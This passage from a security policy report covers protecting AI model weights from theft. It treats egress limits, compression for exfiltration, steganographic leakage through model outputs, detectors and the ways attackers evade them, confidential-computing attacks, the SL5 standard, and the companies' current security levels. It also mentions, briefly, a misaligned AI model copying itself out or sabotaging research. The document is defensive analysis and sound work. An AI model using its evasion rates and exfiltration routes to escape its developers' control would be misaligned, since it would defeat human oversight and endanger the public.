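So an egress limit without good monitoring gives little protection against a thief who compresses the weights well. The calculation also holds p fixed, but a thief who takes a larger share of the traffic is easier to detect.

A developer can solve the formula for B to find the limit it needs. If a thief compresses the weights sixteenfold and uses 1 percent of the traffic, B has to stay below about 17 gigabytes a day for the theft to take at least a year. A developer that does not trust its estimate of f can set it to 100 percent and rely on the limit alone. B then has to stay below 0.17 gigabytes a day, or about 57,000 pages of text. That might be enough for a few hundred researchers, but not for a public service.

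### How small a thief can make the weights

The values 16 and 100 for c come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026). Companies usually compress their models to no less than about a quarter of the original size, because the compressed model has to run quickly. A thief can compress the weights further, accepting that they barely work on arrival and repairing them later with more training.

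The researchers split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to the closest entry in a table of typical patterns. They then did the same with the remaining error, up to four times. After rebuilding the weights from the tables, they trained the model further to restore its abilities. They tested the resulting model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing yields about 25 percent. The compression factors below assume that the original model used 16 bits per parameter.

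| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

Brown and Mazeika had already claimed sixteenfold compression in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier version of the study. The claim depends on the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which is strictly a factor of 14. That model lost only 1.6 points, and the repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01 percent of what Qwen's developers had used. Another measure shows more damage. The model's average error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, so it gave the correct next token about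 a third less probability.

Qwen2-7B lost 22 points under milder compression. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the result is weak evidence about whether larger models are harder to compress. A thief with a large budget could do far more repair training than either model received.

There is much less evidence for a factor of 100. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, a factor of 160, and found that the rebuilt weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not test whether the model still worked. For planning, c = 16 is a reasonable assumption and c = 100 a cautious one, since nobody has tried this on a leading model and the study's measurements of numerical error suggested that larger models are easier to compress. Analysts should also avoid counting compression twice. If a developer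 already runs its model at 4 bits per parameter, S is a quarter of the 16-bit size, and a thief who compresses the weights to 1 bit per parameter gains only another factor of 4.

### Images, speech and video

The same study calculates how the time needed depends on what a service sends to its customers. The thief controls 200,000 customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers they receive, a technique called steganography. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters and takes up 3.6 terabytes, and a tenth of the data in each answer can carry hidden content. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

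| What the average user receives per day | Data per user | Time without compression | Time at c = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

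A single image per user per day makes the theft about 50 times faster. The number of fake accounts and the share of hidden data are upper estimates, but the ratios between the rows do not depend on them.

A developer can avoid much of this by putting the systems that produce images, speech and video outside the limit. The language model then sends them only a short text description over the limited link. This does not work if the protected model generates the images, speech or video itself.

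### Checking answers for hidden data

Egress limits reduce B. To reduce f, a developer can check whether the model wrote the text that left the data centre. Simple filters flag strange strings of characters or improbable wording, but a thief can get past them by encoding the data in choices between equally natural words.

The 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues describes a stronger check. They assume the attacker fully controls the server that runs the model, including everything it sends out, and has an outside accomplice who writes the questions and receives the answers. They also assume the defender has a separate verification server that the attacker has not compromised, has complete and unaltered logs, and can select answers to check in a way the attacker cannot predict.

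A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. With the same model, text and seed, the software should pick the same token every time. To smuggle out data, a compromised server has to interfere with this choice, for example by sending "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The verification server runs a random sample of the logged answers through a trusted copy of the model and looks for tokens that differ from those the seed should produce. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes several times less compute than writing it.

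Even when no one has tampered with a model's output, rerunning the model does not reproduce it perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. This affected about 2 percent of tokens in the experiments. The detector therefore scores how likely it is that rounding explains each mismatch. If that explanation is too unlikely, the detector labels the token "suspicious" when the model ranked it among its most likely choices and "dangerous" when it did not. To avoid detection, a thief must use only the few choices that rounding could explain, which can carry very little data.

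Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (two Llama and two Qwen models), using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a hidden thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the tokens' theoretical capacity to carry information. The paper gives a false-positive rate of below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the main text. For a service that writes a billion tokens a day, the first rate would mean up to 10 million false flags a day, and the second would mean 100,000.

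The developer does not have to check every answer. If 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the developer wants to catch 100 such messages before acting, it needs a sample of 12,460.

The study describes the result as a slowdown of at least 200 times. The comparison is with a thief who can use all the traffic, so in the formula it means lowering f from 100 percent to 0.5 percent. With S and B as before, the times are:

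| Share of traffic the thief can use | No compression | c = 16 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, without verification | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1%, as in the first example | 1,000 days | 62.5 days | 10 days |
| 0.5%, with verification | 2,000 days | 125 days | 20 days |

The first example already assumed that the thief could use only 1 percent of the traffic, so verification only doubles those times. Multiplying them by 200 would count the same obstacle twice. Verification is useful because it gives the developer a reason, based on measurement, to believe that f is low.

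### From scores to a usable alarm

The 2025 study left developers to decide how many flagged tokens should set off an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, on simulated streams of 250 answers from four models. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also took part in the 2025 study. When the attacker did not know the seed, the alarm missed every attack and went off on every honest stream. It missed the attacks because the attacker used only likely tokens, which the detector labelled "suspicious" at worst. The false alarms happened because rounding occasionally produced an unlikely token in honest text.

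Their replacement combines weak evidence from many answers. It is first calibrated on trusted traffic to measure how often honest answers contain mismatches of different sizes. It then keeps a running score, which rises when mismatches become more frequent than they were during calibration, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitor runs, if the prompts and the serving system don't change after calibration. It caught the attacker in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

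An attacker who knows the seed can do better by changing a token only where the top two candidates are almost tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this attacker in every stream at 0.026 bits of hidden data per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it didn't catch the attacker in any stream, even at 0.030 bits, because that model's honest answers already contain many mismatches. A real service sends 250 answers very quickly, so monitoring more answers might expose some of these leaks. But if the attacker's mismatches stay below the calibrated rate, the evidence never builds up.

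A leak of 0.03 bits per token is about 0.1 percent of the traffic if a token is four bytes. With f = 0.1 percent, the thief in the example needs 625 days at c = 16 and 100 days at c = 100. The attacks in the experiments also required the service to give the recipient each token's probability. Anthropic's main interface has no field for this, and Google is phasing its version out. A thief could still extract weights without these probabilities, but more slowly.

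These percentages are less reassuring for very large sites. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak even when a verifier checks the answers by recomputing them. For a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors, their worst-case leak rate is about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in less than three days. A site that large needs a limit on its total output as well as checks on the answers.

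### Making the weights harder to steal or easier to trace

The January 2026 compression study also tested three changes to the weights. One was extra training to reduce the correlations between weights, which makes them harder to compress. This made the compressed weights 3 to 10 percent larger, which would lengthen a 62.5-day theft by two to six days.

Another defence regularly changes the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. Redwood Research had suggested something similar. However, a thief can use a standard matrix calculation to convert the pieces to a common form. In the study's test on a single layer, it then took only tens of training steps to make the layer useful again. Restoring a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence might still delay a thief.

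The researchers thought forensic watermarks the most promising of the three. A forensic watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a particular copy of the weights. They encoded a 128-bit message, long enough to record the time and the data centre, as tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. This took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip, quick enough that a developer could mark every server's copy differently. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

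They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. Their recipe for repairing compressed weights uses about 800 times as much training as the watermark test did, so an ordinary repair might also damage the watermark. Investigators can use the watermark to identify which copy leaked only if they obtain the stolen weights.

### Anthropic's egress control

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an egress control that the company introduced for the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the control "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new measures. To build it, the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and this knowledge was already helping it detect and respond to incidents. Anthropic expected to lower the limits on outgoing data over time, until even a thief who had compromised much of the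 company's other security would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It also saw the control as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

The 2025 document gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot apply the formula to Anthropic's control. The control was part of a standard that did not cover targeted state attacks or sophisticated insiders, and neither did the company's February 2026 risk report.

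Later research co-written by Anthropic staff still supports the method. The 2025 verification study recommends combining egress limits with a rule that the server may send messages only in reply to incoming ones. In April 2026, Rinberg and colleagues called egress limiting a "promising" defence. In October, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues wrote that a developer can monitor and slow the flow of answers but never stop it completely, because the service has to reply to its customers. Outsiders cannot learn from this research how low Anthropic has set its own limit.

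### What gets past the limit

Limiting network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Redwood Research suggests letting only people leave the building once training starts, searching and scanning everyone on the way out, and having maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Developers also have to move weights between sites. Transferring several terabytes to a new data centre requires either an exception to the limit or a courier, and a thief could exploit either.

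Side channels carry information that a count of outgoing data misses. A compromised server can send information by varying the delay between packets or using spare fields in their headers, and it could also use the polarisation of light in an optical cable. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose receives and resends all traffic, evens out the timing and overwrites the spare fields. The verification study assumes that no side channels exist, so its bounds do not cover them.

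A low limit also does little to protect short secrets, such as the key to an encrypted backup stored in a less secure place. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Developers therefore have to protect backups and their keys separately.

Insiders may be able to change or bypass the limit. An administrator could raise it, add an exception for one address or switch off the alarm. A developer with valid credentials could copy a saved model to outside storage through an unrestricted connection. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks in 2025. A limit built into the cable is harder to change than a setting, and requiring two people to approve every change makes it harder for one person to lift a limit in secret.

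An attacker could also secretly run the model on the developer's own machines. Redwood Research considers this much less harmful than theft, since the developer may eventually notice and can then cut the attacker off. Until then, the attacker can use the model without its safeguards, and only the results count towards the limit on data leaving the data centre.

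## Protecting weights in use through hardware, buildings and staff

An egress limit does not stop a technician who opens a server, or a cloud company that owns the machines running a developer's model, from stealing the weights. To stop them, the developer has to protect the weights everywhere they pass through before the model can answer a question. Suppose a developer keeps a finished model in encrypted storage and wants to run it on a rented server with eight graphics processors (GPUs).

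| Where the copy is | Protection | Who could still get at it |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | Encryption, with the key in separate hardware | Anyone who obtains the key |
| About to load | The server has to prove which software it is running before it receives the key | Someone who can forge the proof |
| In the server's main memory | The processor encrypts the memory and keeps the key from the machine's operators | Someone who attaches equipment to the memory |
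| Moving to the GPUs and between them | Encrypted links | Someone who taps a link outside the protected group of GPUs |
| In the GPUs' memory | Access controls | Someone who reads the memory chips directly |

The server should also be on an isolated network in a guarded building, and no single person should be able to switch off any of these protections.

### How confidential computing works

On a rented server, a developer's software normally runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines, and whoever controls it can read their memory. Confidential computing prevents this. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protect the main processor, but language models run mostly on GPUs. Nvidia therefore extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation of chips (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential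 Computing Demystified*, 2025).

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the arrangement on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. A developer could use it to load the weights in six steps:

1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
2. As the software loads, the processor records a measurement of it, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
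3. The GPUs start in a confidential mode and set up encrypted connections to the virtual machine and to one another.
4. The processor and the GPUs sign reports about their own state, with keys that Intel and Nvidia vouch for. These reports are the attestation.
5. The developer's key server, which stands elsewhere, checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the software it expects. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights.
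6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPUs, which decrypt them on arrival.

On Nvidia's B200 chips, the encrypted link carries about 10 gigabytes a second to each GPU. Eight GPUs could therefore load the 0.8-terabyte version of DeepSeek V4 Pro in about ten seconds, if the storage can supply the data that fast.

Sources disagree about whether the weights are also encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, while Jain and colleagues write that they are held there in plain form behind access controls. The protection covers only a connected group of GPUs. According to Jain and colleagues, the largest group Nvidia can protect fills one rack, traffic between racks lacks this encryption, and a single unprotected machine is enough to compromise the protection.

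A developer that uses confidential computing no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or its other customers. It still has to trust the chip maker, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and whoever physically hosts the running machine, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Attestation proves only which code the server loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved software contains a few lines, slipped in by an engineer, that copy the weights, attestation will still correctly confirm that the server is running the approved software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out that outsiders have trouble judging Nvidia's part of the system because it is proprietary and highly complex.

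### What the encryption costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on one eight-GPU server with and without confidential computing. Well-configured services lost about 1 to 3 percent of their throughput, while those with standard software settings lost 30 to 40 percent. A service that needs 1,000 GPUs without protection would need about 30 more at a loss of 3 percent and about 540 more at 35 percent.

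Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending commands to the GPUs, which calculate as fast as before. Each command takes at least 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel, and a model needs many commands to write one token. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and let the GPU replay it, the slowdown fell to 4 percent.

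Training slowed more, by 10 to 13 percent, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. That test used a single server, and the largest training runs use thousands, so their slowdown could be greater. Jain and colleagues cite older studies that found delays of 10 to 20 percent, and they blame these delays for most services still running without confidential computing. If the newer measurements are confirmed outside a vendor's laboratory, speed is no longer a good reason to serve a model without it.

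### What the physical attacks showed

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can't read it directly but can spot repetitions and eventually work out secrets from them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of two attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel's earlier design for personal computers lacked this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and the server version had to cover a terabyte.

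Both attacks require someone to place a device between the server's memory modules and their slots. Experts had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000. They extracted a secret signing key from an Intel machine that had passed all of Intel's checks as fully up to date, and could then use it to sign attestation reports for machines with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail was the first such attack to work on servers with DDR5 memory, as Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap, had worked only on the older DDR4.

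More attacks followed in 2026. In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, presented a small device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption can't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. They used the device to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. Two attacks published in November, Mior and Skyfall, expose data in AMD's confidential virtual machines to a rogue cloud host, which confidential computing is supposed to keep out. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior also allows changes to memory and forged attestation.

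AMD and Intel both treat physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes this position and announces no fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement of it. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so a real fix requires new hardware. In November 2026, Amir reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building in protection against physical attack, though apparently in its Versal line of programmable chips and not in its server processors.

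For model weights, forged attestation matters more than the loss of one server's secrets. If a developer's key server accepts any genuine Intel machine, a thief can extract a signing key from a machine bought for the purpose, without breaking into the data centre. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific processors that are known to be in secure places. A developer that owns its servers can easily list those processors.

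A developer that rents machines needs other evidence of where they are, because ordinary attestation provides none. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the customer noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a second signature, from the cloud provider, to confirm that the machine is in its building. This relies on the provider's concern for its reputation. It offers good protection against a fraudster with a server in a garage, but weaker protection against a bribed technician or a government that can give the provider orders.

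So the hardware mainly protects against remote intruders and curious administrators, and the building has to protect against people with tools.

### CloakLM, a defence in software

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect weights in the GPU's memory, where confidential computing leaves them unencrypted. Serving software usually loads a model's layers in order and places each one in a continuous stretch of memory, so someone who copies the raw memory can piece the model together without knowing where the software put each part. To remove these clues, CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them over the memory in small pages, and fills the connection between the main processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic. The serving software keeps a map of the pages and works as before.

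In one test, the researchers copied GPU memory and tried to reassemble a model. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, but with it they could not rebuild anything larger than 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add about an hour for the 3.3-terabyte DeepSeek file over a single connection, and less if several GPUs load at once. Rearranging the memory again later takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, so a developer can do it occasionally but not constantly.

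CloakLM trusts the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, whereas confidential computing is designed to protect against them. It defends against someone outside that software who can read the GPU's memory or tap its connections, but an intruder who controls the server can read the map. Jain and colleagues aim to make reassembly cost more than training an equivalent model, and eight hours of failed attempts fall far short of showing that. The attacks they tested also predate CloakLM, and they expect determined attackers to adapt. A developer could reasonably add CloakLM to a server that already has confidential computing, but not use it as a substitute.

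### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft of what SL5 would require in practice. The task force began in March 2025 and had around 40 members when its co-lead Thiergart presented it in *Security* (2025). More than 100 security specialists have since contributed, according to MATS, a research training programme, and the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with leading AI developers. The draft's acknowledgements include security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but being listed does not imply endorsement.

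The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families. They are additions to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Outside data waits in a separate area until it passes screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs next to the weights |
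| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity to one another before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double doors let people through one at a time |
| Programme management | 1 | One programme coordinates the response to insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | Vetting gets stricter as access increases |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts with chip makers specify security features |
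| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Staff inspect hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Two encryption devices from different makers protect each link between sites |
| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips refuse to run unsigned code |

The draft's 43 controls are the ones that take longest to put in place. A company can change a password rule in a day, but it can't add shielding to a finished data centre or a security feature to a chip already in production. It also needs time to recruit and vet staff. The draft leaves most other requirements to later versions, so a company that met all 43 would not yet have reached SL5.

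The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Companies would prepare the slow parts now but wouldn't have to work under the strictest rules until a model needs them. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the project, puts the switching time at three to six months. It also says that on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

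If a developer discovers only after training that a model needs this protection, the weights could be stolen during the six-month switch. With a 20 percent annual chance of theft, the chance of losing them in that time is 1 − 0.8^0.5, or about 11 percent. To avoid this risk, the developer would have to start the switch before training ends, or keep the finished model somewhere safe and not use it until the protection is ready.

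### Inside a weight enclave

The design centres on a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network for machines that handle the weights directly. The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, and the enclave is also separate from the rest of that network. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. Researchers can't write and try out code inside it, so they must test and sign every program before it goes in. Experiments that don't need the weights run outside.

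Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network cable may connect it directly to another enclave. Transfers above the egress limit travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery of drives a day, but they call the idea speculative and list the problem among their open questions.

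Another control requires each AI chip to keep its keys where the rest of the server cannot reach them, and to enforce its own limits on which parts of its memory the server may read. Today's chips do not fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on the main processor for memory isolation and for checking code, so an attacker who defeats the main processor's protection also weakens the GPU's. The chips also need protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted, for example by erasing the data when someone opens the casing. Before accepting a delivery, the company would test a sample of the chips to confirm that these features work.

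The draft calls for shielded racks around the machines in the enclave to protect against side-channel attacks that pick up radio emissions. The racks must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power. The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence material, with no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows.

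A company could not serve the public from such a network, because nothing on it may be accessible from outside. Thiergart and colleagues intend the design for a developer that uses its most valuable model internally for AI research. It would suit an unreleased system such as Anthropic's Model 2.

The draft still leaves several important details open. It gives no figure for the egress limit, and it lets a company's own security chief certify the building. The task force itself asks whether that provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A consortium whose members distrust one another would be unlikely to accept self-certification.

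### Vetting staff and limiting what one person can do

People still have to run the enclave, so the draft sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access to custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they also have to report their travel, and custodians have to accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

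A private company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can. It has no access to intelligence files, and privacy laws in US states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. The problem of screening foreign employees to the same standard is also unsolved. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest nation-states and suggest that companies may need government help.

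Vetting also does little when someone threatens an honest employee. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND study, calls for clear procedures for staff to notify government agencies of threats, and for special protection for those who could undermine security on their own.

The draft reduces the number of such people by requiring two people, at least one of them a custodian, to approve any operation on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers. Only custodians may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

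Theft through bribes or threats is less likely if copying the weights takes two people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people can copy the weights and that each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of giving in to a bribe or threat. The chance that at least one gives in during a year is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent. If copying takes two of them, the chance that enough people give in drops to just under 0.5 percent.

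But this assumes that people give in independently. An intelligence service that has recruited one custodian will look for a second, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The government catalogue behind the draft advises companies to consider rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for a recruited employee to work with a chosen partner.

Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, since it could sabotage research or copy itself out. Many of the defences against states would hinder it too, but their first version has no measures specifically for it.

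### Chips, firmware and data-centre partners

The chip maker is the one supplier that has to be trusted however well the enclave is guarded. AI chips in the enclave accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which stops a hacker who has taken over the server from installing their own. This check would not stop someone who had stolen the manufacturer's signing key or altered the chip in the factory. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a backdoor built in during manufacturing could bypass every other protection.

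Companies usually reduce this kind of risk by buying from several suppliers. That is difficult for AI chips because Nvidia has about 92 percent of the market, according to a figure Jain and colleagues cite. Where the market offers little choice, the draft asks companies to check for counterfeit components, examine hardware with X-rays and electrical tests, and require the same security terms in contracts at every level down to their suppliers' suppliers.

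*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the American think tank IAPS with input from 21 experts, warns that an attacker could tamper with a data centre's cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed. AI data centres depend on some components from China, which IAPS considers especially risky, although equipment made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Thieves could also send weights out through the separate networks used to manage the servers, and a developer that monitors only the main connection could miss this.

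Responsibility is often split between the developer, the cloud company, the owner of the building and the equipment makers. IAPS considers weaknesses that fall between these parties' responsibilities among the most urgent to fix. Many new data centres will be built outside Western countries because of limits on energy and permits, and IAPS expects those to be especially exposed. A developer that rents space in one has to ask who employs the guards and who may replace a broken server, as well as what the attestation report contains.

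### Money, time and lost productivity

Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for one company, but IAPS puts data-centre operators' planned investment at hundreds of billions a year. IAPS also argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way. The data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks, so each year of delay adds buildings that operators may later have to convert or give up.

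Lost working time may matter more to a developer than the money. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running code near the weights, leave their phones outside, and send large files by courier. Neither Nevo nor Thiergart and colleagues estimate how much this would slow researchers down, and the speed losses measured for confidential computing cover only machines. Without such an estimate, a consortium can't compare the burden of SL5 with that of delaying a more capable model.

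Nevo argues that companies left alone will spend too little on security, because much of the damage from a theft would fall on others and a company that invests heavily while its competitors do not falls behind. In an essay for the think tank IFP, he therefore proposes a national sprint of two to three years. The White House would coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and research funders. They would develop better tools for checking and rewriting software, share anti-tampering protections that the government has so far kept to itself, and map the supply chain for AI hardware.

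For the buildings, Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study and then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. The pilots would test the equipment and train staff. In an emergency, they could also house models that turn out after training to need stronger protection, which would help with the six-month gap. Full-scale sites would come later. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

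In *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo, Rosen and Covino also recommend a small secure inference pilot to find out whether the advanced measures are feasible and what they cost. They want the NSA to extend its existing partnerships with industry to AI developers and their data centres. IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centres, which governments could require when they buy services or license exports, and public funding for hardware security research. Government cooperation could also give companies access to resources they can't get today, such as NSA-certified encryption devices and the chip makers in the Defense Department's trusted supplier programme.

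The pilot looks like the best place to start, because it is small and could supply the missing productivity figures. Government ownership of the full-scale sites is a harder question for a consortium of several states, because confidential computing requires everyone to trust whoever physically hosts the machines. The other members would have to trust the host government not to copy the weights itself.

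## How well the leading companies protect their weights today

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A company at that level can probably keep out crime syndicates, but not skilled hackers working for a government. The newspaper's sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

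Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks of AI. She thinks somebody should make them do more.

The measures Rosen recommends resemble those in RAND's higher security levels. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants the companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. She also wants the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

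### What RAND could judge from outside

Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described, saying RAND made them without access to its internal systems. RAND did not need that access to conclude that Anthropic is below SL4, the first level meant to stop state agencies, because Anthropic says it does not protect against state programmes that target it.

It is much harder to tell from outside whether a company is at SL3 or just below it. For example, SL3 allows no more than 20 people to make copies of the weights, and an outsider cannot count how many people are able to. Reviewers without access may also miss weaknesses, so the true level could be lower than the rating as well as higher. What Anthropic admits about itself is not evidence about OpenAI, whose rating is based on the two unnamed people and Rosen.

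One grade per company is also a simplification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude models running on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as through Anthropic's own service. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 does not get the company's stronger protections. A government version runs on Amazon's clouds for Secret and Top Secret work, where every user has a security clearance. Some of these copies are probably much harder to steal than others, so a consortium should ask for a grade for each model in each place it runs.

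### What Anthropic says it protects against

Anthropic applies its stronger set of protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to models that could meaningfully help someone cause the catastrophic harms it tracks, such as attacks with biological weapons. ASL-3 is meant to prevent theft by criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders", but not by "sophisticated" insiders or states that target the company.

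Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" here depends on access, not skill. A junior technician who can request an hour on a server that processes the weights qualifies. In Anthropic's February report, the description of ASL-3 mentions only insiders with persistent access, but a footnote adds those who can request temporary access. The footnote excludes far more people at a company where many researchers can make such a request.

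RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders who start with significant access. So Anthropic could meet every goal of ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which is consistent with a rating of "at or just below" that level.

The February report describes ten notable controls:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down transfers out of sensitive systems, so that moving terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice |
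| Two-party approval | Makes a second employee approve each request for access to the weights |
| Approved software only | Stops employees' devices from running anything that Anthropic has not cleared |
| Hardware security keys | Replace login codes with a physical token that does not work on a fake login page |
| Approved devices only | Keeps devices that Anthropic does not manage from logging in to systems with weights |
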